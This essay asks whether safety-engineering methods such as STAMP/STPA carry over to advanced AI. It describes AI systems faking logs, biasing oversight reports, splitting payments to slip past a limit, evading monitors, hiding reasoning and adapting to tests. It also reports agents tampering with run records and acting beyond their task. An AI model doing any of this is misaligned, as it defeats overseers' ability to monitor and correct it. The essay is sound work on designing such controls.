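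These benefits don't require researchers to keep every term. In most hospital documents, "hazards" could replace "negative side effects" with little loss. When a term does add something, researchers could state the engineering category and then how the term differs from it, for example "a false process model, which the AI system may be maintaining deliberately". The longer phrase helps the engineer see which methods to start with and the alignment researcher see which experiment is still missing.

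## Judging whether advanced AI breaks the assumptions

Alignment researchers' stronger reply to the charge of neglect is that engineers' methods depend on assumptions that hold for aircraft and paging equipment but would fail for AI much more capable than today's. Four assumptions matter most: someone can say what the system should do, the system has levels at which people can control it, it does not act on its controllers, and tests show how it will behave. Leveson's accident model, STAMP, depends less on the first two than critics suppose, but the last two are already harder to rely on with today's AI.

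### Someone can say what the system should do

From 2015 to 2021, Steven Byrnes was a physicist at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe to the sun's outer atmosphere, though he didn't work on those projects himself. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* he writes that the engineers knew exactly what each part had to do, such as take a measurement every so many milliseconds with noise within a stated limit, and what heat, vibration and radiation it would be exposed to. They also had detailed models that predicted each part's performance, and they compared test results with those predictions number by number instead of just checking whether the part passed.

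Byrnes thinks nobody could specify in advance all the actions of an AI system that founds and runs companies by itself. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. An AI founder would also be valuable for what it invents, and it would have nothing left to invent if a specification already covered all its actions.

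Byrnes still thinks AI needs the engineers' rigor. The probe's sensors had to work the first time they reached the sun's outer atmosphere. Similarly, developers can test AI safely up to a point, but they must succeed the first time AI systems have a chance to take power that people can't win back. Byrnes considers the engineers' practices the bare minimum for doing so. He guesses that the specification would have to describe the system's motives rather than its actions, and admits that he doesn't know how to write or test one.

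A reader familiar with Leveson's methods replied that engineers need to specify only the outcomes they won't accept and the states that could lead to them. These are the losses and hazards that STPA starts from. For example, if lightning would destroy a machine, engineers treat "outdoors in a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent, and they don't have to specify what the machine should do the rest of the time.

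For an AI founder, one loss might be that customers lose their savings. The hazard would be that the company owes customers more than it can repay, and the constraint would be that it must always hold enough cash to repay them. People can write all three without knowing what the company will sell.

The answer has a weakness, because a company's hazards change when it changes its business, even though the losses stay the same. If the AI founder moves from banking into medicines, someone has to analyze the new hazards. That kind of work took two part-time engineers five months in the Google trial of STPA, so analysts would fall far behind an AI founder that entered a new business every week.

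Byrnes also responds to the suggestion that people could list what the AI must not do, such as break the law. He argues that a clever system that obeys the letter of each prohibition will find loopholes, however long the list is. For example, if a rule forbids payments above $10,000 without a person's approval, the system could move $495,000 in 50 payments of $9,900. If the system instead obeys the spirit of each prohibition, the list could just say "Don't do bad things." Byrnes sees no reason why a system that reliably follows the spirit of a 300-page list would be easier to design than one that follows the spirit of those four words.

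This is a strong objection to any list that the AI system itself has to obey. But a safety constraint applies to the whole system, and something other than the AI can enforce it. For example, the company's bank could refuse to pay out more than a total of $10,000 a day. Another reader suggests limiting physical resources such as electricity and computing power, because engineers understand a power switch much better than they understand the AI. These limits leave other loopholes, such as an account at a second bank. They also work only if someone can recognize the forbidden state, and people who can easily see a thunderstorm may not notice that a company is misleading its customers.

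The long list also has a use that Byrnes's argument leaves out. Even if the system needed only four words, its testers would need the 300 pages to agree on what counts as bad, and they may still disagree. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett and colleagues point out that governments and companies accept different levels of AI risk. They cite Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. Still, people should find it much easier to agree on a few losses, such as mass death, than on everything an AI founder ought to do.

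So Byrnes is right that a full specification can't be written for such a system, and constraints partly substitute for one. Researchers have not settled the matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists "Defining the system's purpose" among the problems that still need work.

### The system has levels to control

STAMP relies on a control structure in which each level constrains the one below it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah enjoyed Leveson's book but doubted that it would help much with technical alignment, which often concerns a single neural network. He considers such a network too unitary for the idea of levels to apply.

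Shah acknowledges that neural networks have some internal levels. In an image-recognition network, lower levels detect edges and higher ones detect things like dogs' faces. But researchers could not describe or direct the middle levels of an advanced AI system the way a manager can tell a doctor to work differently. They could only adjust the system's incentives or speculate about its internal structure. Developers can now use representation engineering to alter some concepts inside a model, though Dung and Mai expect this technique to fail if a model becomes deceptive early.

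An engineer could answer that STAMP has never required a view inside every controller. An airliner's control structure includes the pilots, but engineers don't diagram the levels inside a pilot's brain. Barrett and colleagues make a similar comparison, describing both people and AI systems as "grown", with very large neural networks that are hard to inspect. This seems a good answer to the claim that a unitary component can't fit into the diagram. But engineers have decades of experience with how pilots behave, which partly makes up for not seeing inside them, and they lack that experience with a newly released model.

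Deployed AI systems also have more structure than a single network. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), they can use tools, browse the internet, run code and work with other AI agents. Engineers can limit each of these connections, for example by restricting which files an agent may open.

One comment on Byrnes's post compares a data center full of AI systems to an institution that has to be reliable even though some of its members are not. If one copy in 1,000 is misaligned, the others might catch it. As with any redundant safeguard, this depends on how independently the copies fail.

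Shah's position is compatible with Leveson's in that Shah expects constraints and levels of control to be useful for managing AI's effects on society. One example is a rule that AI systems must report important new technologies to a committee. But someone has to get the AI systems to follow that rule. Shah works on the constraint that an AI system tries to do what its operator wants, because it would help people enforce whatever other constraints society chooses.

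Suppose a manager wants the hospital's AI system to stop sending patient records to an outside laboratory. If the system tries to do what its operator wants, the manager can tell it to stop. Otherwise the manager has to block the connection and look for other ways the records might get out. An obedient system makes many later constraints easier to enforce, but it doesn't make the hospital safe, since the manager may give bad orders. An engineer could accept obedience as a requirement on one component without accepting that the component's alignment is all that matters.

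### The controlled process does not act on its controllers

*Engineering a safer world*, the 2026 essay that recommends Leveson's book, argues that AI differs from other technologies mainly because it can act back on any level of the structure above it. An AI could, for example, persuade its operator to ignore a warning, which a boiler can't do. It could act this way in pursuit of a misaligned goal or because someone told it to. The essay's author worked on models of loss-of-control risk at AISI in 2024.

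The author divides a controller's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and looks for ways in which AI could weaken each of them:

| Controller | What it relies on | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Company running the AI system | Logs of what the system does | False logs, or copies of the system running where nobody keeps logs |
| Company's research division | Enough people to notice problems and object | Sabotage, or automation that leaves few people involved |
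| Regulator | Independence, and the capacity to analyze the technology | Lobbying |
| The public | Reliable information, and the power to apply pressure | Propaganda, or a loss of economic and political influence |

Some of this could happen without a hostile AI system. A company that automates its research to save money also has fewer potential whistleblowers, even if the AI behaves as it should. Suppose the company is hiding a dangerous test result, and each person who knows has an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance that nobody reports it that year is about 36 percent if 20 people know and about 90 percent if only two do.

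The author sees loss of control as a process in which a breach at one level makes further breaches easier. In the hospital, the AI system might write the monthly report that managers use to decide how many of its cases doctors should review. Suppose doctors start by reviewing half of the cases, but each report makes the system look slightly better than it is and managers respond by cutting reviews by a fifth. After six months, doctors would review only about 13 percent of cases and would be much less likely to notice that the reports were wrong. A faulty gauge could also mislead managers, but a technician could recalibrate it, while an AI system that benefits from lighter checking might reintroduce the bias after it was corrected.

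Slow regulation makes this worse. Leveson would prefer company managers to take responsibility for safety, with government stepping in if they can't or won't, but warns that standards can take years to change and may fall behind the technology. The essay expresses hope that AI will help here too, for instance by helping officials anticipate problems or tracing which AI system did what. Such tools could shorten the delay if the AI behind them is reliable.

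Engineers can reply that people have always influenced their controllers, as when a department misleads an executive. Barrett and colleagues add that analysts have used STPA on organizations in which a chief executive directs thousands of people. Together those people form a kind of superintelligence, which the executive controls through layers of management.

This is a good counterexample to the idea that a controller must be more intelligent than what it controls. It is weaker evidence that people could control an AI superintelligence, which Barrett and colleagues call a different challenge. They mention AI's speed, the scale at which it could deceive, and the pressure of optimization. Another difference is that employees have conflicting interests, can go to prison for fraud and often report one another, while copies of a single model might share the same goal and not be deterred by legal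 punishment.

There is some evidence of AI acting against its oversight. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in these cases, and the nonprofit METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. The attempts failed, but they show that engineers can't simply assume an AI system won't act against its oversight.

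The practical response comes from security engineering. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) recommends that developers distrust everything an AI system outputs, including its transcripts and reasoning, and treat the software that records and displays this material as security-critical. In the hospital, the AI system would be unable to edit its own logs, and someone else would write the monthly report. STPA can accommodate both measures because analysts can use it for security as well as safety. But they have to ask what the AI system could do to each arrow in the diagram, as well as what might happen to the arrow by accident.

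### Tests show how the system will behave

Hollander describes two usual explanations for why testers of any machine eventually stop finding new faults. The remaining risk may be low enough to accept, or the testing may have stalled, perhaps because all the tests share some feature that the system responds to. With a highly capable AI system, a third possible explanation is that the system is adapting to the tests strategically. More than one explanation can be true at once, and Hollander calls the attempt to separate them a three-way investigation.

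Hollander would first clear away the bug-like failures, which make up five of the six cases in the hospital taxonomy, because each one left in place is another innocent explanation for a strange result. Comparing the model with its earlier versions can then help, because Hollander argues that strategic deception can't easily appear fully formed. Here are invented results for three versions of the hospital system:

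| Version | Cuts corners in obvious tests | Cuts corners in cases that look like ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% |
| 3 | 1% | 6% |

The growing gap suggests that training is further from solving the problem than the obvious tests alone would indicate. It doesn't prove deception, because the developers may have trained the system on cases that resemble those tests. If so, training on more varied cases should close the gap. Strategic adaptation becomes more likely if the gap instead depends on whether the system has reason to think someone is checking.

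This approach needs some tests that the system can't recognize as tests, and it works best if deception develops slowly. A model that can already plan and predict how people will react might start deceiving them suddenly. Hollander is hopeful about this part of the work, but much less confident about it than about ordinary bugs.

Reliability engineers distinguish *evident* failures, which operators notice in normal use, from *hidden* ones, which they don't. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, gives the example of a flat tire, which is evident, and a flat spare, which is hidden. A hospital can find a hidden failure in a backup pager by testing it every week. But AI developers could accidentally turn evident failures into hidden ones. Training a model to pass a test that tempts it to deceive them may make it more honest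 or only better at passing such tests.

Even a system with no tendency to deceive can behave differently outside the tests. Another reader of Byrnes's post suggested that engineers could at least make AI extremely reliable on narrow tasks. Byrnes replied that a car might be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail nearly every time at high speed in cold rain. He expects an even larger difference between safe tests and a world with millions of highly capable AI systems. He also does not think gradual progress would solve the problem. If a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, testing it at a tenth of the yield and then at two tenths would not make the full-sized weapon safe.

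Engineers would agree that tests are not enough. The probe's engineers couldn't test their sensors at the sun, but they understood heat and radiation well enough to predict what would happen there. AI developers don't have such a reliable theory of how their models behave, so they depend more on monitoring the models in use.

Oversight of an AI agent usually means a monitor, often another AI system, that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning and can step in before the agent does harm. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might become harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* followed in December 2026, with results from tests of models before their release. Several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say in *Evidence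 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's publication, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

Newer models can generally solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over what they write when researchers ask them to leave something out. In some simulations, they also got past monitors more often, and they sometimes reasoned about whether they were being tested. These results mostly show what models can do, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

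Real incidents are somewhat more reassuring. Rein finds that current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers, citing recent incidents that left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. This sample may be biased, because a well-hidden incident would not have been recorded.

AISI has also had to rely on monitoring in its own tests. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations before resuming most of the work. Even testing an advanced model can therefore need its own hazard analysis. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI,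 2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so testing only just before release may be too late.

Tests and monitors still reveal a good deal about today's AI systems. But a monitor that worked on one version may not work as well on the next, more capable one, so the hospital should retest the monitor with each new version.

### When no control structure works

An AI system might break several of these assumptions so badly that nobody could control it. Byrnes thinks developers must then find a way to meet engineering standards, even if that looks impossible. He doubts that existing AI companies have the ability, culture, time or even desire to do so.

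Older industries are more willing to stop. The reliability engineer writing for MIRI explains that they don't begin an operation unless they can show it meets the required level of safety. Very roughly, a well-run refinery will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a particular hazard kills someone. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the risk and choose to fly. On the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to quit if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was higher than 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and even 5 percent is more than 16,000 times Compton's limit.

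The essay acknowledges that the comparison is loose. The survey covered the whole field rather than one project in one year, and the comparison leaves out AI's benefits. Compton's colleagues could also calculate their risk from known physics, whereas the survey figure is based on opinions. But under the older industries' rule, whoever wants to start has to show that it is safe, so the lack of a good calculation is a reason to wait.

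One company may not be able to follow this rule alone. A reader of Byrnes's post expects competitors to overtake anyone who slows down for safety, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for not committing to stop on its own. The MIRI essay therefore favors an international agreement not to build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. In STAMP's terms, the control structure needs a higher level with the authority to stop all the companies.

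Barrett and colleagues argue that STPA could be useful even if artificial general intelligence, or something beyond it, turned out to be uncontrollable. There would be no effective control structure to draw, but the exercise could help designers understand that the system they are planning is uncontrollable and that they therefore should not build it.

Suppose a company wants its AI founder to make payments without waiting for approval. The AI can empty an account in two seconds, and the best monitor takes ten minutes to raise a reliable alarm. Nobody can enforce the constraint that people must be able to stop a ruinous payment. The analyst could propose that the bank hold every payment for an hour to give people time to react. If the business can't survive the delay and no other safeguard is fast enough, the company should drop the plan.

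This goes a little beyond the purpose of Barrett and colleagues' framework, which they say is not meant to settle whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems. It also can't prove whether a system is controllable, because an analyst may miss a workable control structure or overlook a hazard in one that looks convincing. A company that wrongly shelves a system loses money and delays its benefits, but it can return to the plan if someone finds a way to control the system, whereas it may have no way to undo building an uncontrollable one. So if designers search seriously and still can't show how control would work, that is reason enough not to build the system, even without proof that control is impossible.
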